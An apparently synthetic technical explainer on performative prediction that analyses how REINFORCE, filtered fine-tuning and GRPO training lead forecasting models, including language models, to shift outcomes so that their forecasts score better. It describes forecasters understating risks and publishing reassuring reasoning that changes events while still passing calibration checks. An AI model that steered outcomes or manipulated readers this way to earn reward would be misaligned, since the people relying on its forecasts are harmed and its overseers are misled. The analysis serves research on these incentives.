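# How reward-trained forecasters learn to influence their outcomes: policy gradients, performative gradients and derivative-free methods

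## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and the two parts of the gradient

A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. Forecasts about people are often performative because people read them and act on them, while weather forecasts mostly are not. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the mathematical framework that most later work uses, and it opens with the example of a bank that predicts credit default. The bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of defaulting, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments raise the risk further, and the estimate no longer matches the risk of the loan the bank actually made.

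A forecast can also help to prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, which helps to bring the death about. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Forecasts can prevent their predicted outcomes even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. In an example used throughout the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), drivers leaving a concert all take the route that a navigation system predicts to be fastest, and congest it.

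The size of such effects is hard to establish from records. A U.S. auditor who doubts that a company will survive the coming year issues an adverse "going concern" opinion, which the company must disclose, and lenders who read it may withdraw credit. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) examined 20,773 firm-years between 2000 and 2014. Of the 1,535 firms with an adverse opinion, about 18% filed for bankruptcy within the year, against a little over 1% of the others. Auditors also see confidential documents, however, so the gap may reflect that knowledge more than any effect of their opinions. Assuming that this private information was slight, the paper estimated that an adverse opinion multiplies the risk of bankruptcy by 111 on average. The factor fell to about 4 when private information was assumed to matter more, and to 1.5 under one skewed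 distribution. The size of the effect is therefore close to unknown, and its direction is partly an assumption, because the model rules out the possibility that an opinion lowers the risk.

### Forecasts that come true once published

An auditor's opinion is a yes or a no. For a forecast that states a probability p, the *outcome response* f(p) is the probability that the event happens once forecast p is public. If f is constant, the forecast has no influence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, which its readers consult when deciding whether to withdraw their money. They take

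f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, the probability of the run is about 25%; if it prints 75%, the probability is about 77%. The printed number is correct at exactly 10%, 60% and 90%. A *stable forecast*, or fixed point, is a forecast that is accurate once published, so that f(p) = p.

Economists once disputed whether stable forecasts exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever f is continuous, because a continuous curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. A discontinuous f may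 have no stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which the event is certain for any forecast below one half and impossible for any forecast above it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomized forecasts can still match outcomes, up to a small error and as judged by a chosen collection of statistical tests, however abruptly the outcomes respond to the forecast.

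### Scoring a forecast that has influence

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss of a forecast p is (p − Y)². If the event has a fixed probability q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the forecast's inaccuracy. The other term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome, which remains in the loss even when the forecaster knows q exactly. The forecaster controls only the inaccuracy, so the best report is p = q. This makes the Brier loss a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that reporting one's true belief is best when the report cannot change the outcome. It is strictly proper because every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, is also strictly proper.

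Once the forecast influences the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the variance f(p)(1 − f(p)) also depends on the forecast, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed.

Perdomo and colleagues consider models in general. *Deploying* a model with parameters θ means putting it into use and observing the outcomes that follow. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of data that results from deploying that model. This distribution depends only on θ, not on which models were deployed earlier. Deployment may change the features that a model reads as well as the outcomes, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances to pass. Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) uses "outcome performativity" for a narrower setting, in which a prediction affects the outcome it concerns. For a single yes-or-no question with fixed features, the distribution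 map reduces to the outcome response f(p), which is the probability of the event when the forecast p is published.

Two measures of loss follow. The *performative risk* PR(θ) is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about. The *decoupled risk* DPR(θ, θ′) is the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that arises when θ is deployed. The deployed model comes first in this notation, though some papers reverse the order. With a loss ℓ on data point z,

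DPR(θ, θ′) = E over z ∼ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ′), and PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

When forecast d is published and forecast p is scored on the resulting outcomes, the expected Brier loss is DPR(d, p) = (p − f(d))² + f(d)(1 − f(d)).

A model is performatively stable if, on the data its own deployment produces, no other model has a lower loss. If the scoring rule is strictly proper and the forecaster can report any probability, this is equivalent to f(p) = p. A *performatively optimal forecast* is one with the lowest performative risk, whether or not it is accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. Data from one deployment are enough to show that a model is the best fit to its own outcomes, but showing that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the outcomes that model would have produced.

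### The direct term and the influence term

In the performative risk, θ appears twice: in the loss, and in the distribution over which the loss is averaged. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate the two by the product rule. If D(θ) has density g(z; θ), then PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) g(z; θ) dz, and

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) g(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇g(z; θ) dz.

The first integral is the *direct term*. It accounts for the change in the forecast while holding the outcome distribution fixed, and can be estimated by averaging ∇ℓ over a sample of outcomes. The second integral is the *influence term*, which accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome distribution. Estimating it requires information about how that distribution changes with θ, and outcomes collected under one fixed forecast don't provide any.

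For a single published forecast under Brier loss both terms are short. The performative risk is

PR(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

Differentiating the squared losses while holding f(p) fixed gives the direct term, 2(p − f(p)), which is zero exactly when the forecast is accurate. Differentiating the probabilities while holding the losses fixed gives the influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p). The slope f′(p) is how fast the event's probability rises with the forecast. The factor 1 − 2p equals (1 − p)² − p², the loss if the event happens minus the loss if it does not. A forecaster who publishes a number below one half loses more if the event happens, and so gains from anything that makes the event less likely, while a forecaster who publishes a number above one half gains from anything that makes it more likely.

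A stable forecast sets the direct term to zero. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* shows that when the performative risk is strictly convex, the optimum is where the two terms sum to zero. Whether a training method reaches a stable forecast or the optimum depends on whether its updates include the influence term.

### A worked example

Take f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The event happens 20% of the time if the published forecast is 0 and 60% of the time if it is 1. Under Brier loss:

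- the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p²
- the direct term is 1.2p − 0.4
- the influence term is 0.4 − 0.8p
- their sum, the full gradient, is 0.4p.

The stable forecast satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.4p, which gives p = 1/3. The full gradient is positive for every p above 0, so lowering the forecast lowers the expected loss, and the performatively optimal forecast is 0.

| Forecast p | Event probability f(p) | Inaccuracy (p − f(p))² | Outcome variance | Expected loss | Direct term | Influence term |
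|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | −0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 | −0.160 | 0.240 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.800 | −0.400 |

A forecast of 0 is wrong, since the event still happens one time in five, but it earns a lower average loss than the accurate forecast of 1/3 because it makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict. The loss from forecasting 1/3 is 0.444 when the event happens and 0.111 when it does not, or 0.222 on average. Forecasting 0 incurs the maximum loss of 1 in a fifth of cases and no loss in the rest, for an average of 0.2. Moving from 1/3 to 0 adds 0.04 to the average loss through inaccuracy and removes 0.062 by reducing the variance of the outcome.

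Data collected while 1/3 was the published forecast do not show this gain. On those data, a forecast of 0 has a decoupled risk of 0.333, compared with 0.222 for the forecast in use. Its loss falls to 0.2 only after it is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning means fitting current conditions better, and steering means moving the data to a distribution that permits a smaller loss. Moving from 1/3 to 0 worsens the fit to current conditions, but steering lowers the loss by more than the worse fit raises it.

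Two published models give the same numbers. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score it receives. One setting of their parameters, at the edge of the range they allow, yields this outcome response with the same stable and optimal points. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an event whose probability drifts part of the way towards the forecast. With an initial probability of 1/3 and a drift of 0.4, his formula for the expert's best report under the quadratic rule also gives 0 if the expert faces no penalty for misreporting. In Chan's drift model, an expert lowers the report when the initial probability is below one half and raises it when the initial probability is above one half.

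The optimal forecast under the Brier loss is so extreme partly because that loss caps the penalty for a confident miss at 1. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty when an event happens after a forecast of 0. With the same f, its optimal forecast is less extreme, at about 0.18, but still inaccurate, because the event then happens about 27% of the time.

No strictly proper rule removes the problem altogether. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for each such rule, some outcome response has a single stable forecast that is not optimal, even among responses that dampen every change in the forecast. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also stable. The Brier formulas show why. At a stable forecast the direct term is zero, so the full gradient can be zero only if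 the influence term is too, which happens only by coincidence, when f′(p) = 0 or p = 1/2.

Accurate forecasts can also differ in expected loss. If f(p) = p for every p, all forecasts are stable, yet a forecast of 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have none. Perdomo proves more generally that, for some distribution maps, a perfectly calibrated predictor has the highest performative risk in the class of predictors being compared. In the bank-run example, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, and the accurate forecast of 60% has 0.24. The newspaper gets its lowest possible expected loss, 0.054, by printing that a run is certain, after which a run happens about 95% of the time.

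## How sampling and scoring forecasts counts their influence

When a forecaster varies the number it publishes, some outcomes follow lower numbers and others follow higher ones, so any effect of the number on the event shows up as a difference in average loss. Outcomes under a single forecast don't allow this comparison.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples each output at random from a probability distribution, its *policy*, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, for neural networks whose units behave randomly. The version below minimizes losses instead of maximizing rewards as his did, which only reverses the sign.

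### One update

Take a forecaster with parameters θ and policy π, scored by Brier loss. One REINFORCE update has five steps.

1. The forecaster samples a forecast p from π.
2. People see p. This sampled number is the *released forecast*.
3. The event happens with probability f(p), which gives Y = 1 or Y = 0.
4. The training program computes the loss (p − Y)².
5. It computes ∇ log π(p), the direction in which to move θ to make the sampled forecast more likely. It multiplies this by the loss and moves θ a small step the opposite way.

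The loss is never negative, so every update makes the sampled forecast less likely. A higher loss reduces its probability more. Because probabilities must sum to one, forecasts with lower average losses gain probability from the rest.

The product (p − Y)² ∇ log π(p) is the *score-function estimator*. "Score" here is the statistician's word for the gradient of a log-probability and has nothing to do with scoring rules. None of the five steps requires the training program to know f. To see why the average update nevertheless includes the slope of f, write the expected loss as a sum over every combination of forecast and outcome:

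J(θ) = Σ over p and Y of π(p) · P(Y | p) · (p − Y)².

P(Y | p) is f(p) when the event happens and 1 − f(p) when it does not. The parameters θ appear only in π(p). Differentiating, and using the identity ∇π(p) = π(p) ∇ log π(p), gives

∇J(θ) = Σ over p and Y of π(p) · P(Y | p) · (p − Y)² ∇ log π(p) = E[(p − Y)² ∇ log π(p)].

The last expression is the average of the quantity in step 5. The outcome response contains no trainable parameter, so it contributes no derivative of its own and need not be modeled. It still determines how often each loss occurs, because every Y comes from f(p). Williams called his algorithms simple partly because they follow the gradient without building a model of how reward depends on output.

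J(θ) is the performative risk averaged over the policy, so its gradient contains both the direct term and the influence term. Suppose the policy draws p from a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation σ small enough that nearly every sample lies between 0 and 1. In the worked example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.2(μ² + σ²). Its derivative with respect to μ is 0.4μ, which matches the full gradient found earlier for a single forecast. At μ = 1/3 the direct term is zero, so the average REINFORCE gradient of 0.133 comes entirely from influence.

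For this policy, Williams gives the gradient of log π(p) with respect to μ as (p − μ)/σ². The average update is therefore the covariance between loss and forecast divided by the variance of the forecast, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to losses against published forecasts. He describes REINFORCE in general as measuring a correlation between variations in behaviour and performance. That correlation is the same whether a lower forecast scored better because it was more accurate or because it made the event rarer.

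The proof assumes, as Williams notes, that the network's weights don't affect the reward once the output is fixed. For a forecaster, this means that people respond only to the released forecast. If readers learn that a forecaster habitually understates risks and correct for it, P(Y | p) also depends on θ. REINFORCE misses this effect, and capturing it would take the score function of the outcome distribution, ∇ log P(Y | p), in addition to the policy's. Williams also assumes that the environment responds the same way throughout training and that one trial does not affect the next.

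### Two possible reports

The smallest case that shows the effect has two reports, 0.233 and 0.433, each 0.1 away from the stable forecast of 1/3. If the event had a fixed probability of 1/3, both reports would have the same expected loss, 0.2322, so training would not favor either.

With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the event happens 29.3% of the time after the lower report and 37.3% of the time after the higher one. The expected losses are 0.2109 and 0.2376. Each report still misses the resulting probability by 0.06, so the whole difference of 0.0267 comes from the variance of the outcome, which is smaller when the event is rarer.

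θ is the log-odds of choosing the lower report, and the two reports start out equally likely. The gradient of log π is then +0.5 for the lower report and −0.5 for the higher one, and a single update can take four values.

| Released forecast | Event | Loss | Loss × ∇ log π | Frequency, with influence | Frequency, event fixed at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 | happens | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
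| 0.233 | does not happen | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.353 | 0.333 |
| 0.433 | happens | 0.321 | −0.161 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| 0.433 | does not happen | 0.188 | −0.094 | 0.313 | 0.333 |
| Average | | | | −0.0067 | 0 |

The losses and gradients are the same in both scenarios. Only the frequencies differ, and they are enough to turn an average of zero into a steady push towards the lower report. (The average is negative, and training moves θ against it, so the log-odds of the lower report rise.)

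A higher forecast can instead make the event less likely, as when a warning prompts people to take precautions. With f(p) = 0.467 − 0.4p, the stable forecast is again 1/3 and the two reports are again equally inaccurate. The expected losses are now 0.2536 for the lower report and 0.2269 for the higher one, so the same update rule favours the higher one, without anyone having to specify the direction of influence in the training program.

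### The regression update

Regression trains a forecaster differently on the same events. The forecaster computes a number p from its parameters, people see it, and the outcome Y arrives. The training program then differentiates (p − Y)² with Y held fixed, which gives 2(p − Y)∇p. The outcomes average f(p), so the average update is

2(p − f(p))∇p,

which is the direct term alone.

The outcome responded to the forecast here, just as it did under REINFORCE, but the regression update misses this response because it treats the recorded Y as a constant when differentiating. In the notation of Oesterheld and colleagues, the update follows the gradient of the expected score with a *stop-gradient* in front of f(p), meaning that it uses the value of f(p) but treats its derivative as zero. Averaging the derivatives of individual losses therefore gives a different result from differentiating the average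 loss, whereas the two agree in ordinary regression because the outcomes do not depend on the forecast.

The two updates also use different information from an outcome. If the event does not happen, regression lowers the forecast, because a lower number would have fitted that outcome better. REINFORCE uses only the loss that the released number incurred, and it learns which numbers do well by comparing many such losses. This discards most of the information a single outcome provides about accuracy, but it is also why REINFORCE's updates account for the forecast's influence on the outcome.

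### Where the two updates lead

In the worked example, both methods start at a forecast of 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1 and follow their average updates. The regression forecast approaches the accurate value, reaching 0.380 after 10 updates, 0.346 after 20 and 0.334 after 50. For REINFORCE with a narrow bell-curve policy, the mean forecast is 0.332 after 10 updates. It passes the accurate value without slowing down and continues toward 0, reaching 0.221 after 20 updates and 0.065 after 50.

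In an appendix to the paper with the bank-run example, Treutlein and Hudson analyze when regression-type updates settle on an accurate forecast. For any differentiable proper scoring rule, they show that the gradient with f(p) held fixed equals g′(p)(f(p) − p), where g′(p) measures how sharply the rule penalizes small errors near p. For Brier loss, g′(p) is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which makes the steps larger near 0 and 1 but doesn't change their direction. The gradient is therefore zero at every stable forecast, where f(p) = p, and if g′(p) is always positive, it is zero only there.

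Whether training reaches a stable forecast p\* depends on the slope of f at p\*. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if f′(p\*) is below 1, the scoring rule is strictly proper with g′(p\*) positive, and both are smooth enough near p\*, then gradient updates with a small enough learning rate converge to p\* from any nearby starting point. The distance to p\* shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. If the slope exceeds 1, raising the forecast by one point raises the event's probability by more than one point, so the forecast is then too low and the next update raises it further.

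Refitting the forecast completely after each deployment means setting the next forecast equal to the last observed f(p). This converges only under a stricter condition, that the slope lies between −1 and 1. With a slope of −2, a forecast one point above the stable value leads to a refit two points below it, then one four points above, and the error keeps doubling. Small gradient steps avoid this overshoot.

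In the bank-run example, the response has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at the accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. Regression training on that response moves the forecast to 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any starting point above it. The starting point determines which of these two self-fulfilling forecasts the newspaper ends up printing, regardless of the loss at each.

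These convergence proofs cover updates that use the exact probability f(p). Treutlein and Hudson show that updates from single outcomes are the same on average, and they rely on an analogous theorem by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) for convergence. They also prove that if a forecaster trained on the average loss over all past outcomes settles on a number strictly between 0 and 1, that number is a stable forecast. The appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues extends the local result to events with more than two outcomes, under a stricter limit on how strongly the outcomes respond.

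Policy gradient algorithms, which include REINFORCE, instead optimize for the performatively optimal forecast. Treutlein and Hudson state this briefly and without an experiment, but the derivation above supports it. They add that Q-learning has the same target. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the average score for each possible output and chooses the output with the best estimate. In the two-report example, its estimated losses would settle at 0.2109 and 0.2376, and it would choose the lower report from then on.

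Treutlein and Hudson illustrate the difference with a game. One player, the forecaster, picks a forecast p to score well against a probability q, and the other picks q to match f(p). If both move at once, only a stable forecast leaves neither player able to do better by changing their choice. If the forecaster moves first, knowing that q will follow, the best move is the performatively optimal forecast. REINFORCE makes the forecaster the first mover, because the loss is calculated after the world has responded to the forecast.

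Selection outside the training loop can restore the incentive to influence outcomes, which regression leaves out. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever accumulates the best score. Even if each candidate uses a stop-gradient internally, its score depends on outcomes that its own forecasts influenced, so the search favours candidates whose influence improves their scores.

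### Whether REINFORCE reaches the optimum

A gradient method may not reach the best forecast, because it compares only the forecasts it samples, and a narrow policy samples only forecasts that are close together. In the bank-run example, the expected loss has two low points, 0.078 at a forecast of about 3% and 0.054 at a forecast of 100%, with a peak near 52% between them. A narrow policy that starts at 50% will usually drift down to 3%, where runs happen about 8% of the time, and never reach the 100% forecast, which would score better. Williams reports the same tendency to stop at local optima in his simulations, and in 1992 he had no general theory of where REINFORCE converges.

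Later work supplies such a theory for forecasters that choose from a short list. *Small steps no more* (2025) studies REINFORCE on a policy with one adjustable weight per option, converted to probabilities by the softmax function. It proves that the probability of choosing the best option tends to 1, almost surely, at any constant learning rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) had already proved convergence for sufficiently small constant rates. The 2025 theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two options have the same average reward. A forecaster choosing among 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% in the worked example meets both conditions, so its probability of publishing 0% would tend to 1. The theorem does not cover the same list under the bank-run response, because forecasts of 10% and 90% tie, each with an expected loss of 0.09. *Small steps no more* leaves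 ties as an open question. If 90% is removed from the list, no two forecasts tie, and the forecaster would converge to 100% wherever it started.

The guarantee depends on how slowly such a policy concentrates on one option. Williams had conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms carry a small risk of settling permanently on an inferior choice, partly because a related rule was known to do so. That rule moves the probability of a rewarded choice a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If one choice happens to be rewarded several times early on, the alternative's probability shrinks geometrically, and the learner may never sample it again. Under softmax REINFORCE, the steps get smaller as one option comes to dominate, and *Small steps no more* shows that the learner therefore keeps sampling at least two options forever. The theorem does not cover a language model, whose parameters are shared across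 many questions, and it gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes.

### Baselines and variation

A *baseline* is a reference loss b that the training program subtracts from each sample's loss before multiplying by ∇ log π(p). With a baseline near the average loss, forecasts that do better than average become more likely outright, and the updates become less noisy. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled forecast. Its contribution is

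E[b ∇ log π(p)] = b Σ over p of ∇π(p) = b ∇(Σ over p of π(p)) = b ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. The baseline may vary from question to question, and it may be a running average of earlier losses, even losses that earlier forecasts influenced. An average over other forecasts on the same question also qualifies, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows, provided that it is independent of the forecast being scored.

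So an ordinary baseline does not remove the incentive to influence outcomes, because it subtracts the same amount from the losses of the lower and higher reports and leaves the gap of 0.0267 between them. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains that a baseline that depends on the sampled output can bias the gradient, because it no longer factors out of the sum. For example, subtracting the outcome variance f(p)(1 − f(p)) for each sampled p would leave only the inaccuracy (p − f(p))². Both reports would then score 0.0036, which would remove the preference between them, but computing that baseline requires knowing f.

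Reducing the noise matters because the average update is much smaller than the spread of individual updates. When the two reports are equally likely, the average is 0.0067 in size and the standard deviation is 0.143. It takes about 1,800 published and resolved forecasts before the average is twice its standard error. Subtracting the mean loss of 0.224 reduces the standard deviation to 0.089 and the number of forecasts needed to about 700. The gap between the reports is proportional to the slope of f, so a response one tenth as steep would require roughly a hundred times as many forecasts.

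A forecaster that never varies its output learns nothing from REINFORCE, because it has no losses from other reports to compare with its own. If w is the probability of the lower report, the average gradient is w(1 − w) times the difference in expected loss, so the gradient is zero when w is 0 or 1. Learning also slows as the policy narrows. In the two-report example, with average updates and a learning rate of 1, the lower report goes from 50% to 90% of forecasts in about 500 updates and takes about 3,600 more to reach 99%.

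Training tends to reduce the variation in the sampled forecasts. In the bell-curve example, the expected loss, 0.2 + 0.2(μ² + σ²), falls as σ shrinks, so gradient updates narrow the policy as well as lowering its mean. Williams's simulations showed that with nonnegative rewards and no baseline, σ may collapse to zero before the mean reaches a local maximum of expected reward. A policy that narrows early can therefore stop well short of the optimum.

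### Fine-tuning on the best-scoring forecasts

A developer can train a forecaster without reinforcement learning code by sampling forecasts from the model, keeping those that scored well, and fine-tuning the model to reproduce them. This fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, but it can still include the influence term.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) calls this reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning and lists several published methods for training language models that use it, including STaR and ReST. Each sample contributes the gradient of its log-probability, weighted by its reward, with negative rewards set to zero. When the samples come from the current policy, the average of these contributions is the REINFORCE gradient for the adjusted reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients as one formula, where the methods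 differ only in the source of the samples and the coefficient on each. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model trained on its own correct answers, but its argument assumes that the gradients of right and wrong answers are equal and opposite at the steps where they differ.

Suppose the filter keeps a forecast when its Brier loss is below 0.25, which means the forecast was on the correct side of one half. In the two-report example, both reports pass when the event does not happen. The filter keeps 70.7% of the lower reports and 62.7% of the higher ones. Refitting the model to the kept forecasts multiplies the odds of the lower report by 1.13. After 20 rounds of sampling, publishing, filtering and refitting, the lower report makes up about 92% of forecasts. If the event's probability were fixed at 1/3, the filter would keep two thirds of each report and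 the odds would stay even.

Filtering also has a second effect that can look like influence, because a pass-or-fail test is not a proper scoring rule. When the event has a fixed probability of 1/3, every forecast below one half passes this test equally often, so the filter does not reward accuracy among those forecasts. With a stricter cutoff of 0.1, only the lower report, 0.233, can pass, and only when the event does not happen. The model then learns to publish 0.233 whether or not anyone reads it. A drift towards extreme forecasts under filtered fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to influence events. Weighting each sample by a reward such as one minus its Brier loss avoids this distortion. The odds of the lower report then grow by 3.5% per round if forecasts influence the event, and do not grow otherwise.

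The filter counts influence only if each forecast was released before its outcome occurred and was scored on that outcome. If the events had already been decided, the filter compares forecasts on outcomes that none of them could affect. Fine-tuning on the outcomes themselves does not count influence, even if the forecasts could have affected the events. Training a model to output "yes" for events that happened and "no" for those that didn't is regression with the logarithmic score, and the average update has only the direct term.

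### Sampled reasoning and a differentiated forecast

An update can miss a forecast's influence even when the released forecast varies at random. A bell-curve forecaster can produce its number as p = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. Williams shows that differentiating through such a formula gives gradients for μ and σ. For the loss (p − Y)² with Y held fixed, the gradient for μ is 2(p − Y), which averages to the direct term alone. The update includes the influence term if it multiplies the loss by ∇ log π(p) instead of differentiating the loss.

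A language-model forecaster may combine the two. It writes out some reasoning z, sampled from its policy, and then computes a final probability p = h(z) without further sampling, for instance by reading off the probability it assigns to the word "yes". The training program can apply REINFORCE to the reasoning and differentiate the loss through the final step:

(p − Y)² ∇ log π(z) + 2(p − Y) ∇h(z).

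Williams treats networks that mix random and deterministic units in this way and shows that the combined gradient is unbiased as long as the derivatives passed backwards are unbiased. For a performative forecast, 2(p − Y) is a biased estimate of how expected loss changes with p, since it omits f′(p)(1 − 2p). The REINFORCE part includes every effect of choosing one line of reasoning over another, including any change in the outcome. The differentiated part moves the final number towards accuracy but leaves out the number's effect on the outcome.

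The two parts can work against each other. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to a forecast of 0.233 and another to 0.433, and the final step, which is differentiated, can shift both by the same learned amount. REINFORCE makes the first line of reasoning more common because its losses are lower. The average forecast then falls below the average event probability, so the final step learns a larger shift. By the end of training, the model always uses the first line of reasoning and the shift is 0.1, which cancels the understatement and brings the published forecast to the accurate 1/3.

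The differentiated step cannot undo influence that the reasoning exerts directly. Suppose the forecaster also publishes its reasoning, and one version of the text reassures readers in a way that makes the event less likely at every forecast. The probability of the event given forecast p is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p with the original text and f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p with the reassuring one. The differentiated step brings the forecast to 1/3 after the original text and 1/6 after the reassuring one, and both forecasts are accurate. The expected loss is 0.222 with the original text and 0.139 with the reassuring one, so REINFORCE selects the reassuring text. Training has then halved the probability of the event, but a calibration check would find nothing wrong because the forecast matches the new probability.

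## How language-model forecasters are trained on outcome rewards

Published language-model forecasters usually write their probability as text after their reasoning. The probability is sampled along with the reasoning, so the policy gradient would include any effect the forecast had on the outcome that determines the reward. Most of these systems, however, train on events that were over before the model forecast them.

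### From a question to an update

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

1. The developers pick a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close.
2. They add news headlines from before that date to the prompt. Later headlines could give away the outcome.
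3. The model samples several answers to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and its own probability p.
4. The training program looks up the recorded outcome Y and gives each answer the reward −(p − Y)², the negative Brier loss. An answer without a readable probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward.
5. A policy-gradient update makes the answers with better rewards more likely.

For the last step, most systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the G answers have rewards r₁ to r_G, with mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, answer i gets the weight

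Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

This weight replaces the raw reward in the REINFORCE update. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference model.

Suppose four answers to one question give 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, and the event does not happen. Their losses are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.195. Before division by σ, the weights are +0.155, +0.105, +0.035 and −0.295, so the update makes the first three answers more likely and the last one less likely. The group-mean baseline includes each answer's own reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that this only multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, which is three quarters for a group of four.

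ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a different baseline. The model produces one extra answer greedily, by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the training program subtracts that answer's reward from the reward of each sampled answer. A sampled forecast becomes more likely if it scores better than the greedy one. Turtel and colleagues also use the name ReMax, but describe a learned baseline trained alongside the model. Neither version divides by the standard deviation.

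### Why dividing by the standard deviation distorts forecasts

All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose they cluster around a value m with a small spread s. If the event happens, raising the forecast improves the reward at a rate of 2(1 − m), and the group's rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − m)s. If the event does not happen, lowering the forecast improves the reward at a rate of 2m, and the standard deviation is about 2ms. Dividing the rate by the standard deviation cancels the size of the error, leaving an upward push of 1/s when the event happens and an equal downward push when it does not.

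For an event with a fixed probability q, the average push on the forecast is therefore

- without the division: 2(1 − m)q − 2m(1 − q) = 2(q − m)
- with the division: q/s − (1 − q)/s = (2q − 1)/s.

Without the division, the push is zero when the forecast is accurate. With the division, the push does not depend on m, and it drives the forecast towards 0 if q is below one half and towards 1 if q is above.

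The same thing happens with a group of two answers. Suppose the event has a probability of 1/3 and the answers are 0.233 and 1/3. The accurate answer, 1/3, has the lower expected Brier loss, by 0.01. But after the division, the better-scoring answer in each group gets a weight of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between their scores. The lower answer scores better whenever the event does not happen, which is two times in three, so GRPO moves the model away from the accurate forecast.

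Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the effect on simulated questions with known probabilities, using a simple forecaster that could choose any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, it predicted 1% for every category of question with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above one half. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of experiments that used CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Its accuracy at picking the likelier result was almost the same either way, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the miscalibration.

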